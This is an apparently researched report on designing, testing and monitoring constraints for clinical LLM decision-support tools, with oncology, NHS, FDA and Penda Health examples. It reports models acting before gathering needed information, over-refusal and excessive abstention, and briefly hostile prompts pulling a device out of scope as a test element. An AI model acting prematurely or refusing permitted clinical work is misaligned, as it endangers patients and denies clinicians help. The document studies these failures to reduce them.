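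Deterministic code scored the answers and labelled the errors. Two oncologists checked a sample and agreed with 93.1% of the scores. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, got 37.2% of the guideline questions right, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, got 15.8%. Of all the questions, 42.1% got no correct answer from any of the nine models. That figure is less alarming given that it includes two-thirds of the colorectal cases, and doctors tend to publish reports of unusual treatments. For the guideline questions alone, the figure was 35.7%.

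One of the three failure modes the researchers describe is choosing the wrong pathway. A doctor treating liver cancer, for instance, has to decide between the surgery, transplant and drug treatment pathways before choosing among the options within one. All the models failed on the same 64.5% of the questions that required this kind of choice, and on the same 77.2% of those that required moving the patient to another section of the same guideline. For questions about options within a pathway, the figure was only 21.7%.

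Another failure was acting too soon. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview acted instead of asking for more information in 27% and 33% of cases, compared with 5% to 9% for the other seven models. A "hard failure" occurs when a model acts although the guideline calls for more information, or picks a treatment before confirming that the patient is eligible. The two models had hard failure rates of 20.6% and 20.9%, compared with 4.2% to 7.7% for the others.

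Zhang and colleagues attribute this to tuning for agentic work, which rewards a model for finishing tasks with little back-and-forth. They tested finished products, not training methods, so the explanation is plausible but unproven. Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped to ask for evidence 155 times and its successor four times, which fits the explanation.

Some of these hard failures may be less dangerous than they sound. More than half of the guideline questions concern a point where the guideline permits two or more treatments, and under the scoring, the model should generally ask for more information before choosing. A model that picked one of the permitted treatments could therefore have been scored as a hard failure. Readiness to act also had some benefit, since GPT-5.5 did best on both kinds of pathway question, though it still got fewer than one in five right.

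In the last failure mode, the model mentioned the correct next step in its reasoning but did not choose it in its final decision. This happened in 3.1% to 9.1% of cases, most often with cautious models. Typically, the model listed the right treatment among several and then asked for more information. The scorer looked for a mention of the right step, so a model that listed enough possibilities would sometimes get credit for knowledge it did not have. For decision support, this failure may be the easiest to tolerate, because a doctor who sees the options can choose among them, but an interface that displayed only the final decision would hide the right answer.

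Results also depend heavily on the kind of scenario. In *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (2026), Feier, Kocaman and colleagues scored eleven models from 0 to 1 on 690 synthetic scenarios. Average scores ranged from about 0.8 in areas such as legal liability and billing to at least 0.97 in following guidelines. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.973 but scored zero on at least one scenario. The researchers all work for John Snow Labs, which sells healthcare AI. GPT-5, one of the models tested, did the initial scoring.

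Models could score 0.97 for following guidelines in one evaluation, while the best model in another answered only 37% of guideline questions correctly. The tasks and most of the models differed, but the gap shows that a maker cannot rely on a good score from someone else's test. The test scenarios have to match the tool's intended use.

### Matching causes to constraints

Hospitals hold morbidity and mortality conferences, where staff reconstruct a case that went badly and decide what to change. In *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026) propose doing the same for AI errors, ending with a remedy for each failure. In one of their five illustrative cases, a tool suggests trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for an older patient who takes warfarin. The antibiotic strengthens warfarin's effect and can cause bleeding. The remedies include a deterministic interaction check and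 review by a pharmacist. Remedies in the other cases are also mainly software checks and human review, although the method allows for changes to a prompt. Mui and colleagues did not test whether the remedies work.

The table below applies the same idea to five causes of failure. It is the author's synthesis, and none of the studies tested all of its pairings.

| Cause | Instruction | Better data | Software check | Interface change | Excluded use |
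|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | No, unless it contains the missing fact | Yes, if someone curates the source | Yes, for facts in a database | Partly, by showing the source | Yes, for topics with no good source |
| Missing patient information | Unreliable | Yes, if another record holds it | Yes, for gaps the maker foresaw | Yes, by asking the clinician for a specific fact | Yes, if the information is never available |
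| Wrong threshold for acting | Yes, if it states the cost of each error | No | Yes, where a protocol exists | Partly, by offering options | Yes, where nobody can agree on a threshold |
| Misplaced confidence | Only by removing pressure to be decisive | Partly, by reducing errors | Not if it relies on the model's own confidence | Partly, by showing evidence to check | Yes, where the clinician cannot check |
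| Work outside the tool's scope | Unreliable | No | Yes, for exclusions recorded as codes | Yes, by having the clinician choose the pathway | Only if something enforces it |

### Missing knowledge

Giving a model the knowledge it lacks can reduce errors, but how much depends heavily on the quality of the source. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. Without help, the models made high-risk errors (wrong answers that could plausibly lead to real harm) 12.0% of the time. A short explanation written by a clinician cut this to 2.6%, while material that software retrieved from Radiopaedia, a radiology reference site, cut it only to 9.6%.

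The clinicians knew the right answers when they wrote their explanations, so no one should expect a real product to match the 2.6% error rate. Still, the gap suggests that the maker of the antibiotic tool would do better with a small, pharmacist-checked library than with a search of everything available. Adding one distracting sentence to the clinicians' explanations raised the error rate to 3.5%.

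For simple facts, a database is safer than a passage of text. Normand and colleagues suggest looking up a medicine's ingredients in an authoritative source, which would have caught the errors about Monomil XL. A similar lookup might prevent some of the mistakes they classify as misunderstandings of UK practice. For example, code could check a list of tablet strengths, find that ramipril does not come as a single 3.75 mg tablet, and suppress the warning about a duplicate.

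The clinician in the NHS study disagreed with the fixed safety indicators in 22 of 73 cases. The clinician always agreed with the two firmest rules, which flag anti-inflammatory painkillers in patients with peptic ulcers and certain heart drugs in patients with heart failure, but agreed only half the time with the rule that flags missing liver tests in patients on methotrexate. A software check that blocks a reply therefore suits a firm contraindication much better than a rule with many reasonable exceptions.

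### Missing patient information

One patient in the NHS study was a 39-year-old woman with type 1 diabetes whose GP record showed no insulin. The model recommended starting insulin urgently. She must already have been taking it, since people with type 1 diabetes cannot live without it, and her supply probably came from a hospital. Medical knowledge could not have revealed the missing prescription, but it should have led the model to flag the record as possibly incomplete.

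The best remedy is to connect the tool to the hospital's prescribing data. Failing that, code could treat type 1 diabetes without insulin as a sign of an incomplete record, but someone has to foresee each gap. *MedClarify* (2026) reports that diagnostic accuracy fell systematically when researchers hid one category of information at a time, such as symptoms, past history or laboratory tests, so there are many gaps to foresee.

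Prompting models directly to ask follow-up questions made their diagnoses worse on MediQ, a benchmark in which models can request more details about a patient, according to earlier work cited in *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026). Models also struggle to tell whether they have enough information. *ClinDet-Bench* (2026) documents both premature judgements and excessive abstention, and in the oncology study the best model answered only 24.1% of the missing-information questions correctly. An instruction to ask more often might reduce premature judgements but increase excessive abstention, a form of over-refusal.

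A form that asks the GP for a specific fact avoids this problem, because the maker decides in advance what the tool needs. When the record has no recent eGFR, the antibiotic tool could ask the GP to enter one instead of withholding its reply.

A model may not use the information it has. *RxEval* (2026), a test of medication recommendations, includes cases in which GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro overlooked information that was plainly in the record, such as an allergy or a current medicine. Code that compares each suggested drug with the allergy list could catch many such oversights, which more data will not correct.

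### The wrong threshold for acting

A model can judge a patient's risk correctly and still give bad advice, because the decision also depends on how harmful each possible mistake would be. Suppose that missing an emergency is *r* times as harmful as sending someone to hospital unnecessarily, and that *p* is the probability of an emergency. The expected harm is *p* × *r* if the patient stays at home and 1 − *p* if they go to hospital, so sending them is the better choice when *p* is greater than 1/(1 + *r*). This threshold is 50% if the two mistakes are equally harmful, and about 17% if a missed emergency is five times as harmful.

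Yamin, Kelly and colleagues used this reasoning in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) to re-examine a test of ChatGPT Health, a patient-facing service that had recognised only 48% of clear emergencies. They could not reproduce the service, so they tested several models, including GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind it. All of them ranked cases well by risk. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals.

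Instructions address this cause better than any other, provided they specify how serious each error is. "Be cautious" is too vague, since a cautious GP might either prescribe an antibiotic or withhold one. Better data would not help much, because no medical fact determines how many unnecessary referrals are worth accepting to avoid one missed emergency.

An instruction can also reduce one kind of error while increasing another. In *CARE-Bench* (2026), another patient-facing test, GPT-5.5 with a triage prompt missed only 9.8% of urgent cases but rated 39.4% of cases as more urgent than they were. Gemini Pro instead underestimated the urgency of 42.8%.

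Where clinicians have already agreed on a protocol, software can apply its threshold directly. *ALLMTS* (2026) is a system for telephone and telehealth triage that makes the model choose from a fixed set of guidelines and then answer each guideline's assessment questions. It rated 2% of cases too urgent, compared with 44% for an LLM working alone.

No such protocol could settle whether the frail 80-year-old woman in the NHS study should restart a statin, because that depends on her prognosis and what she wants from treatment as well as her age and diagnoses. A tool could reasonably set out the case for and against and leave the decision to her and her GP.

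### Misplaced confidence

Wind and colleagues' results suggest that withholding replies in which the model has low confidence would still let through most of the dangerous errors. They measured confidence by asking each question repeatedly and checking how consistently the model gave the same answer. On a scale of 0 to 100, models without outside evidence averaged 94.9 for correct answers and 87.8 for high-risk errors. About two-thirds of the high-risk errors had a confidence of at least 80. Taking a majority vote among repeated answers or three models did not solve the problem either.

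An instruction to state uncertainty has a similar weakness, because it depends on the model detecting when it might be wrong. Devanand and colleagues suggest that a model should state when evidence is weak, which may still help with questions where the sources themselves express doubt. A developer can also remove instructions that push the model to be decisive, like those in the NHS study's prompt.

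The more promising approach is to give the clinician something to check, such as the patient's eGFR beside the limit in the guidance. A confidence percentage would probably be worse than nothing, since a high figure could discourage the clinician from checking. If the clinician has no time or means to check a kind of answer, the maker should exclude that use.

### Work outside the tool's scope

The antibiotic tool's system prompt includes the line "If a question falls outside this purpose, say so and stop." To follow it, the model must first recognise that a question is outside the tool's purpose. The oncology study suggests that this kind of judgement is hard for models, since they did worst when they had to move a patient to a different pathway. Combining models would not have helped much, because the questions that none of the nine could answer were concentrated in those cases. Zhang and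 colleagues propose a separate classifier to predict when a case is beyond a model's abilities, but they did not build one.

Code can enforce some exclusions without the model's judgement. It can read a patient's age from the record and block questions about children, and it can do the same for pregnancy or dialysis if they are recorded. Suspected sepsis is harder to detect, because the suspicion may exist only in the GP's mind or in a sentence of the question. Here, the interface could include a step where the GP confirms that the patient has an uncomplicated infection before the tool answers. This takes a few seconds and leaves the choice of pathway to the GP, who has seen the patient.

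A maker can also exclude a task that the tool does badly. In the NHS study, the model was much better at noticing that something was wrong than at deciding what to do about it. The maker could limit the tool's intended use to flagging patients for a pharmacist and remove the proposed actions from the screen. The GP would then not see advice such as stopping verapamil immediately. But the model flagged 46.3% of patients who met none of the safety indicators, and the clinician agreed with about nine in ten of the flags in the sample. A practice that lacks the staff to review its patients' medicines would gain little from a list of nearly half its patients.

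## How is a constraint written, tested and kept current?

After choosing a kind of constraint, a developer still has to write it, show that it reduces the failure without causing others, and check it again whenever part of the tool changes. The following steps combine medical-device risk management with ordinary software testing:

1. Describe the failure pattern, including the circumstances in which it occurs.
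2. Rate the severity of the possible harm and measure how often the failure happens.
3. Find the cause.
4. Choose the constraint.
5. Write a requirement that a reply can clearly pass or fail.
6. Test it on cases that nobody used to write it.
7. Check for new errors and over-refusal.
8. Record the link from the hazard to the constraint, and from the constraint to its test.

### A dosing failure, step by step

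Suppose an early version of the antibiotic tool's system prompt included the instruction "be careful with dosing". The developer tests it on 400 questions, including 60 requests for a dose. For 18 of those requests, the model calculates a dose from the patient's eGFR, although the retrieved guidance bases doses on creatinine clearance.

If an error pattern is described as "calculates a dose from eGFR where the guidance uses creatinine clearance", a tester knows exactly what to look for. "Dosing errors" would be a poor description because it also covers misread tablet strengths and other mistakes with different causes.

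A clinician then rates the harm that could follow if a prescriber acted on each reply without checking it. How often failures occur in practice depends on what prescribers ask as well as on how the model answers. The model failed on 30% of the dose questions, which is 4.5% of the whole test set. If only 2% of real questions ask for a dose, the failure would affect 0.6% of all real questions. Even a low failure rate may still be unacceptable if the harm could be severe.

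To find the cause of an error, the developer changes one thing at a time. If the errors disappear once the record includes creatinine clearance, the model lacked patient information. If the model has the right numbers but still makes an arithmetic error, the calculation belongs in code. Asking the model why it made the mistake is less reliable, because its explanation may not match what produced the answer.

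The maker could add a dose calculator, but it would need evidence for every antibiotic and patient group. Suppose it decides to keep dose calculation out of the tool, using an instruction to the model and a code check that compares any dose in the reply with the retrieved passage. The requirement might read:

> If a prescriber asks for a dose, the tool must reply that it does not calculate doses, and may give only doses that appear in the retrieved guidance. If a prescriber asks how long a course should last, the tool must give the duration in the guidance. In testing, none of 300 new dose questions may produce a calculated dose, and at least 95 of 100 new duration questions must get an answer.

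Testers should almost always agree about whether a reply contains a dose that is not in the passage, whereas they could easily disagree about whether it was "careful". The duration questions test for the over-refusal described earlier, in which the model treats course length as part of dosing.

This requirement is for the developer and testers. The system prompt can be much shorter: "Do not calculate or adjust doses. You may quote doses and course lengths from the guidance supplied." If that wording fails the test, the developer can enforce the same requirement in code instead and keep the same test questions.

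The test questions have to be new because a developer who keeps revising a prompt until it passes a fixed set may end up with a prompt that works only on that set. Old questions can still show whether a fixed fault has returned, but they no longer show how the tool handles unfamiliar cases. Clinicians should also write down the right answers before they see the tool's replies, since the output apparently swayed the clinician in the NHS medication study.

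The developer then reruns the questions unrelated to doses. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) found that models followed stated requirements less accurately, on average, as the prompt stated more of them, and that accuracy fell most in smaller models. The models in that study are now old, but the finding is a good reason not to add a sentence to the prompt after every failure.

Finally, the developer records the chain:

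| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The patient receives the wrong dose of an antibiotic |
| Failure pattern | The model calculates a dose from eGFR where the guidance uses creatinine clearance |
| Cause | The record lacks creatinine clearance |
| Constraint | The dosing instruction and the dose check in code |
| Test | 300 dose questions and 100 duration questions, all new |
| Result | No calculated doses; 97 duration questions answered |
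| Configuration tested | Versions of the model, prompt, code and guidance library |

*From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026) recommends links of this kind for medical devices in general, and says makers must update the analysis when requirements, software, complaints or other evidence change. The paper would let an LLM propose hazards and controls, but qualified engineers would check the evidence before accepting them. The record also helps a developer who wants to shorten the prompt two years later, because it shows why the dosing line is there and which test to run after deleting it.

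### How much a perfect score proves

A tool that passes 100 dose questions without a failure could still fail on about 3% of such questions in practice, by the usual 95% standard. If its true failure rate were 3%, it would still pass 100 independent questions about one time in twenty (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05).

Dividing three by the number of tests approximates the limit. The 300 questions in the requirement above bring it down to 1%. A maker who wants to rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000 needs about 3,000 tests without a failure.

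The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Neither 100 rewordings of one question about one patient nor ten runs of ten questions count as 100 independent tests, although repeated runs show how much the replies vary. Testers tend to write complete, tidy questions, whereas a GP between appointments may type four words.

Failure rates are particularly hard to estimate for small groups of patients. If the test set includes only 20 people with a kidney transplant and the tool makes no mistakes with them, its true failure rate in that group could still be about 14%.

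### An alert threshold

Some constraints adjust how readily a tool raises alerts. For example, a hypothetical tool reviews 1,000 clinic visits in which clinicians made 50 serious errors, and it raises at most one alert per visit. The developer tries two alert thresholds.

| | Original threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 40 | 36 |
| False alerts | 200 | 60 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 17% | 38% |
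| Serious errors missed | 10 | 14 |

The stricter threshold more than doubles the share of alerts that are correct, from 40 out of 240 to 36 out of 96. It removes 140 false alerts but misses four more serious errors, a ratio of 35 to one. By the reasoning applied earlier to emergencies, the change is worthwhile only if missing one serious error does less harm than 35 false alerts.

Judged only by clinicians' time and the number of errors detected, the stricter threshold probably isn't worthwhile. If a clinician needs ten seconds to dismiss a false alert, 35 of them take about six minutes, which is little time to spend on preventing a serious error. But an alert prevents an error only if the clinician acts on it. Suppose clinicians act on 60% of correct alerts at the original threshold, which corrects 24 errors. The stricter threshold detects fewer errors, so they would have to act on 67%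 of its correct alerts to correct as many. If fewer interruptions raised the figure to 80%, they would correct about 29, and the stricter threshold would be safer.

The table doesn't give that response rate, so the developer has to measure it with clinicians. False alerts can also do direct harm. In Lyell and colleagues' experiment, false alerts led students to leave out safe drugs.

The developer should also examine the four errors that the stricter threshold misses. If all four are prescriptions for drugs to which the patient has a recorded allergy, a separate software rule could catch them without bringing back the false alerts. If they have nothing in common, the tool could show the weaker alerts as notes that do not interrupt the clinician. Either way, the developer should check the choice on another batch of visits, because with four of 50 serious errors missed, the true share could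 plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya, faced a similar choice when it tuned its tool's alerts.

### When a failure should narrow the intended use

The maker should consider excluding a patient group or task when a failure could cause serious harm, still happens more often than a preset limit allows despite other constraints, and occurs mostly in cases that someone can recognise before the tool answers.

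For the antibiotic tool, patients with a recent acute kidney injury might be such a group. eGFR formulas are valid only when kidney function is steady, so even a recent value can be misleading after an acute injury. Suppose the tool gives unsuitable advice for 9 of 40 patients in this group and 6 of 500 others. The developer instructs the model to look for a falling eGFR, tests it on 40 new patients, and still finds 7 failures. Another rewording is unlikely to be enough, so the developer could change the intended-use statement to exclude patients whose kidney function is changing rapidly.

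The exclusion must then be enforced and tested separately. Code could withhold the reply when two recent eGFR results differ by more than a set amount. This check would miss patients who have had only one blood test, so the interface might also ask the GP whether the patient has been acutely unwell.

Excluding a group of patients would not help with the six failures among the other 500 if those failures had nothing in common. If the tool failed mainly in people over 75, excluding them would also be a poor answer, because many patients with reduced kidney function are that age and the tool would lose much of its purpose. A developer who compares twenty groups will probably find one that looks bad by chance, so the pattern should appear again in new cases before the developer rewrites the statement.

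The maker can also have good reason to exclude a group in which the tool has not yet failed. If the test set includes only 20 transplant patients and the tool fails in none of them, its true failure rate in that group could still be 14%. The maker could collect more cases or exclude the group until it has them.

### Working backward from the model

Changing the intended use in response to test results departs from the usual order of European risk management. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, the manufacturer defines an intended use and then identifies, estimates, controls and monitors its risks. Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine*, call this "forward-walking" and argue that it is not enough for LLMs. They want manufacturers to also work backward, starting with what the model can do, then considering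 the users, hazards and uses that follow from it, and finally arriving at the intended use.

Their example is an imaginary tool that helps GPs decide whether to refer patients with suspected lung cancer. The GP uploads notes and a chest X-ray. The maker intends the tool for patients aged 40 to 85 with common symptoms, and excludes emergency care and decisions about follow-up such as CT scans. When a GP asks it to rule out a lung abscess and the model answers, the tool in practice now covers lung disease in general.

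Attempts to reduce a risk can widen the model's use further. In the same example, the model invents symptoms that are not in the patient's notes and wrongly diagnoses empyema, a collection of pus around the lung. The maker trains it on more examples of empyema, a disease outside its intended use. The model gets slightly better at diagnosing empyema but still invents symptoms.

Onitiu and colleagues propose adding steps to the existing process. The maker would first establish which kinds of question the model can answer and how clinicians need to phrase them. It would then document which risks its controls reduce and which remain, and plan to monitor problems, such as fabrication, that no control fully removes.

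The argument is persuasive about unexpected uses. GPs will ask the antibiotic tool for doses because the model can answer, and a maker who wrote the intended-use statement before trying the model might not foresee this. But the example is hypothetical, and as Onitiu and colleagues acknowledge, the existing process already requires makers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse and to revise their analysis. Their concern that a model will learn new diseases while in use applies less to most current tools, because lasting changes in a deployed model's behaviour usually come from updates rather than from its conversations.

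Working backward also risks letting a maker claim any task the model scores well on, even if clinicians don't need help with it. To guard against this, the proposal requires evidence on an actual clinical task instead of exam questions.

### Benchmarks for escalation, scope and calibration

FDA's August 2026 discussion paper offers a way to organise such tests. The amount of evidence would depend on the function's place on the risk grid. FDA would want makers to test the deployed configuration, not just the model, according to the law firm WSGR's briefing *FDA Introduces a Potential Review Architecture for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

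Innolitics lists ten elements that FDA might ask makers to benchmark, three of which concern safety. The last column of this table applies them to the antibiotic tool.

| Element | What FDA would want to probe | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising danger and escalating | How soon the device escalates as a case develops, whether it reassures too readily, and whether it escalates too little or too much | The GP first describes a bladder infection, then adds that the patient is confused and has low blood pressure |
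| Staying in scope | Whether hostile prompts, emotional pressure or a long conversation can draw the device outside its purpose; over-refusal also counts as failure | The GP asks three times for a dose, then asks how long the course should last |
| Calibration and deferring to clinicians | Whether the device is falsely confident about contested or outdated information | The library contains both the British and the New Zealand kidney-function limits |

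The other elements cover clinical knowledge, information gathering, calculations, communication, reliability across repeated runs and rewordings, and performance in different patient groups. A tenth element applies to agentic systems, which plan and carry out tasks in several steps.

The first two safety elements can conflict. If the GP's new details suggest sepsis, a model that follows the system prompt's instruction to "say so and stop" stays in scope but fails to escalate. The developer could let the model name the worrying signs before it stops. In the United States, the developer would need to word that instruction carefully, because a tool that raises an alarm for sepsis could lose its exemption from device regulation.

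FDA would expect makers to set the test methods and pass marks in advance, and to use judges, including any LLM judges, that are independent of both the maker and the model's developer. FDA also recognises that public benchmarks can mislead, partly because a model may have seen the questions in training. After benchmarking, a maker would confirm the results under realistic conditions, for example in shadow mode, where the tool runs on real cases but nobody treating the patient sees its output.

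The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to FDA's use of the term "competency" because a general label could imply humanlike ability. It wants tests of specific tasks under the intended use, such as recognising when to escalate. That seems right for narrow tools, because a good score for clinical knowledge would be weak evidence that the antibiotic tool quotes the correct limit.

Lenz identifies a more serious gap, which is that FDA does not discuss how makers should write design requirements for a device with such varied output, even though pass marks should come from those requirements. For example, a benchmark for "staying in scope" is of limited use to a maker who has not decided whether the length of a treatment course counts as dosing.

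### A new model under an old prompt

A constraint that passes every test can still fail after a model update. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) points out that changes to a model, prompt or document library can alter a product's behaviour without a visible change to the product's code.

The best measurements of how a model update affects an unchanged prompt come from outside medicine. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested how well models judge whether documents are relevant to a search. With the same prompt, GPT-5 Mini got wrong 28.0% of the judgements that GPT-4o Mini had got right. Smaller updates within a generation generally caused fewer of these errors. The size of the effect may be different for clinical questions, but there is little reason to expect medical prompts to be unaffected.

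*(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (2023) found that 55% of model updates helped one prompt and hurt another. The simplest prompt lost accuracy in 75% of updates, while a prompt with few-shot examples (sample inputs with the desired outputs) lost accuracy in 45%.

Changing the model is especially likely to disrupt behaviour that the prompt never mentions. *What Prompts Don't Say* compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 and found that performance fell in 22.9% of cases. Drops of more than 20% affected 5.9% of the unstated requirements, almost twice the share among stated ones. For example, the antibiotic tool's original model might always have put the date beside the eGFR, so nobody wrote an instruction for it. A new model might leave the date out, and a test set based only on the prompt would not reveal the omission.

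Average accuracy can hide such changes. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying LLM systems safely, proposes measuring the share of requests for which the type of outcome changes between versions, such as from an answer to a refusal. Suppose the developer reruns 400 questions after an update, and both versions answer 320 and decline 80. If the new version declines 30 questions that the old one answered and answers 30 that the old one declined, the outcome has changed for 60 of the 400, or 15%.

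Some of those changes may be improvements, so a clinician has to read the 60 replies. The measure also does not detect when a reply changes from a correct limit to a wrong one, because both count as answers. *RADE* therefore pairs it with scoring for correctness and recommends adding new cases alongside the fixed set.

No reliable shortcut seems to exist for finding the cases that got worse after a model update. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for one across six updates and six benchmarks. The new model's confidence best predicted these cases on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, but other measures did better on harder mathematics and code.

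Developers often revise the prompt when they adopt a new model. If the results then get worse, nobody can tell which change caused it. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing business AI systems, treats changing both at once as the riskiest kind of change and advises testing each part separately before combining them. For the antibiotic tool, that means testing the new model with the old prompt, the old model with the new prompt, and then both together.

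Model updates can also disrupt software checks. In a small set of coding tests, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that some Claude models added explanations when told to return only code. If the antibiotic tool's code cannot find the kidney-function limit because a new model phrases it differently, the code should withhold the reply.

### Changes made by the supplier

A developer can often specify a fixed version of a model, which prevents the supplier from replacing it without notice. This works only until the supplier retires that version. For services that can change unannounced, Innolitics suggested to FDA in 2024 that makers repeat a performance test every night.

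Nightly tests need a baseline, because an LLM's replies vary even when nothing has changed. In *Test Before You Deploy*, database code written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests that the supplier made an unannounced change, but a single failure could just as easily be chance. Running the unchanged tool several times beforehand shows how much its replies normally vary.

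In its discussion paper, FDA asks how makers should detect and evaluate changes that suppliers make to their models. Covington reports that the agency is interested in contracts and technical controls. Hall Render advises companies to negotiate notice of updates, rights to audit the supplier and plans for service failures. Suppliers could also voluntarily give FDA confidential information about a model, including any commitment to announce updates.

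FDA is considering three kinds of monitoring after a product goes on sale:

- repeating the benchmarks on a schedule and after events such as a change of model
- having independent clinicians review samples of real inputs and outputs
- watching for declining performance as patients, data or parts of the model change.

The schedule matters because, as Lenz notes, performance can drift without any distinct change that would prompt a new test. FDA also asks whether stronger monitoring could justify accepting more uncertainty before a product goes on sale. Innolitics, whose customers are device makers, strongly favours this approach. It has some merit for rare errors, since few makers can run thousands of realistic tests before launch. But monitoring finds those errors only after they have reached patients, so it is a poor substitute for testing where one mistake could kill. In Lenz's experience,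 FDA has been reluctant to accept this approach for other devices.

Responsibility for this work is also disputed. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that healthcare provider groups want FDA to hold developers responsible for their tools' safety and performance because developers are best equipped to evaluate them. The argument is strongest for model updates, which a clinic may be unable to detect.

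According to Arnold & Porter, the options for approving changes range from the maker recording a change in its own quality records to FDA giving permission before the change takes effect. A predetermined change control plan falls between the two. It lists future changes and their tests, and FDA approves it in advance. UpDoc has such a plan for its LLM product. Hall Render doubts how well these plans suit LLM devices, since a maker can hardly describe the next model before its supplier has built it.

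A plan could instead specify the tests and pass marks that any new model must meet. Innolitics describes these plans as "test-driven development, but you're getting your tests pre-approved". This would work well for failures the maker already knows about, such as calculated doses. But a new model may fail in ways that no existing test covers, so the plan would also have to require new cases and some clinical review.

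## How did a Kenyan clinic network tune its tool's prompts and alerts?

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, with more than 1,000 patient visits a day in total. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship. Clinical officers treat everything from coughs to chest pain, often with no senior colleague to consult. Since 2024, they have had a decision-support tool called AI Consult, which uses an OpenAI model to check their work for errors. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda developed the tool and includes its prompts in full.

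### The first version

Penda already had a rule-based system that showed reminders for some common conditions. Within a year of its introduction, adherence to national guidelines rose from 40% to over 90%, though Penda was running other quality programmes at the same time. The system could not help with the many problems its rules did not cover.

In February 2024 Penda added the first version of AI Consult. A clinician clicked a button in the patient's record, chose what the model should review, and received written feedback. Penda's quality team then audited 100 randomly chosen cases, scoring the feedback from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). The team found nothing unsafe. It scored the feedback 5 in 64 cases, 4 in 21 and 3 in 14, and could not judge the remaining case because it had too little documentation.

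In a larger review, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of trained physicians examined 1,469 records from July to September 2024, when the first version was still in use. They found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of the records, and in 67 cases the harmful advice reached the final notes. If the true rate was 7.8%, an audit of 99 cases would find no harmful recommendations only about once in 3,000 attempts, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the reviews. More likely, the physicians judged the replies more strictly than Penda's own staff did, although the two reviews also covered different months.

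Penda's more immediate problem was that clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct feedback. OpenAI attributes the low uptake to the design, which required clinicians to interrupt the visit to ask for help. A clinician who is confident in a wrong diagnosis also has little reason to ask.

### Five prompts and three colours

The second version, from January 2025, runs automatically. When a clinician finishes typing in an important part of the record and moves on, the software sends everything entered so far to the model, which returns green, yellow or red. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though they can still leave their decision unchanged.

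Penda chose GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, over slower reasoning models because late feedback is little use during a visit. It did not train the model further, so almost all the clinical tailoring is in the five prompts, one for each part of the record.

| Part of the record | What the model receives | A red example from the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Vital signs and main complaint | Age, sex, measurements and complaint | Headache, blurred vision and very high blood pressure in late pregnancy |
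| Clinical notes | The above, plus history and examination | High fever and severe headache in a child, with no check for a stiff neck |
| Investigations | The above, plus tests | A stool test for severe chest pain |
| Diagnosis | The above, plus the diagnosis | Simple bladder infection in a patient with fever and flank pain |
| Treatment | The above, plus medicines and referrals | Only paracetamol for a severely dehydrated child |

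The prompts have a similar structure. The one for treatment contains:

1. the model's role and setting, a record system in Nairobi used by clinical officers
2. definitions of the colours, with red for problems such as unsafe drugs, wrong doses or missing essential treatment, and yellow for lesser ones such as cough syrups of doubtful value
3. a short summary of guidelines, including how much fluid to give a dehydrated child
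4. the required output, which is exactly one colour, a reason and a suggested action, in a format that software can read
5. few-shot examples, one for each colour.

The guideline summary names nitrofurantoin as a first-line drug for urinary infections but gives no kidney-function limit. The definition of red mentions contraindications only in general, so the model would have to supply the limit from its training data. The invented antibiotic tool described earlier has the same weakness. The omission probably matters less at Penda, where the median patient is about 21 and blood chemistry tests are expensive or slow.

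One line of the prompt explains that Zefcolin is a cough syrup, not a cephalosporin antibiotic. A model that confused the two could raise false alarms about antibiotics for colds. Korom and colleagues do not explain why Penda added the line, but it looks like a fix for an error someone had seen. The physicians who reviewed the first version found that its fabrications most often involved acronyms or drug names.

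Each review is a new conversation, so the model has no memory of what it advised a few minutes earlier. This may be why one clinician complained that the tool "keeps on changing the approach of management".

The suggested action is often worded as an order. In one published case, a clinician prescribed metronidazole, an antibiotic, for a 17-month-old with uncomplicated diarrhoea. The model returned a red alert with the advice "Discontinue metronidazole", and the clinician removed the drug. The advice was sound, but the US FDA might well treat that wording as a directive.

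### Moving a threshold with words

AI Consult has no numerical threshold between yellow and red. The model chooses a colour by comparing the record with the definitions and examples, so Penda could change how often alerts appeared only by rewriting those definitions and examples.

Some changes made the tool stricter. Penda considered vital signs essential for choosing tests and making a diagnosis, so it added examples in which leaving them out led to a red alert. The final prompt is inconsistent, because one line assigns yellow to a breathing complaint with no recorded respiratory rate, but a later line and an example of a four-year-old with a cough assign red. The model may well follow the example, but a developer could not predict the colour from the text. A few test cases with the respiratory rate missing would probably have exposed the conflict.

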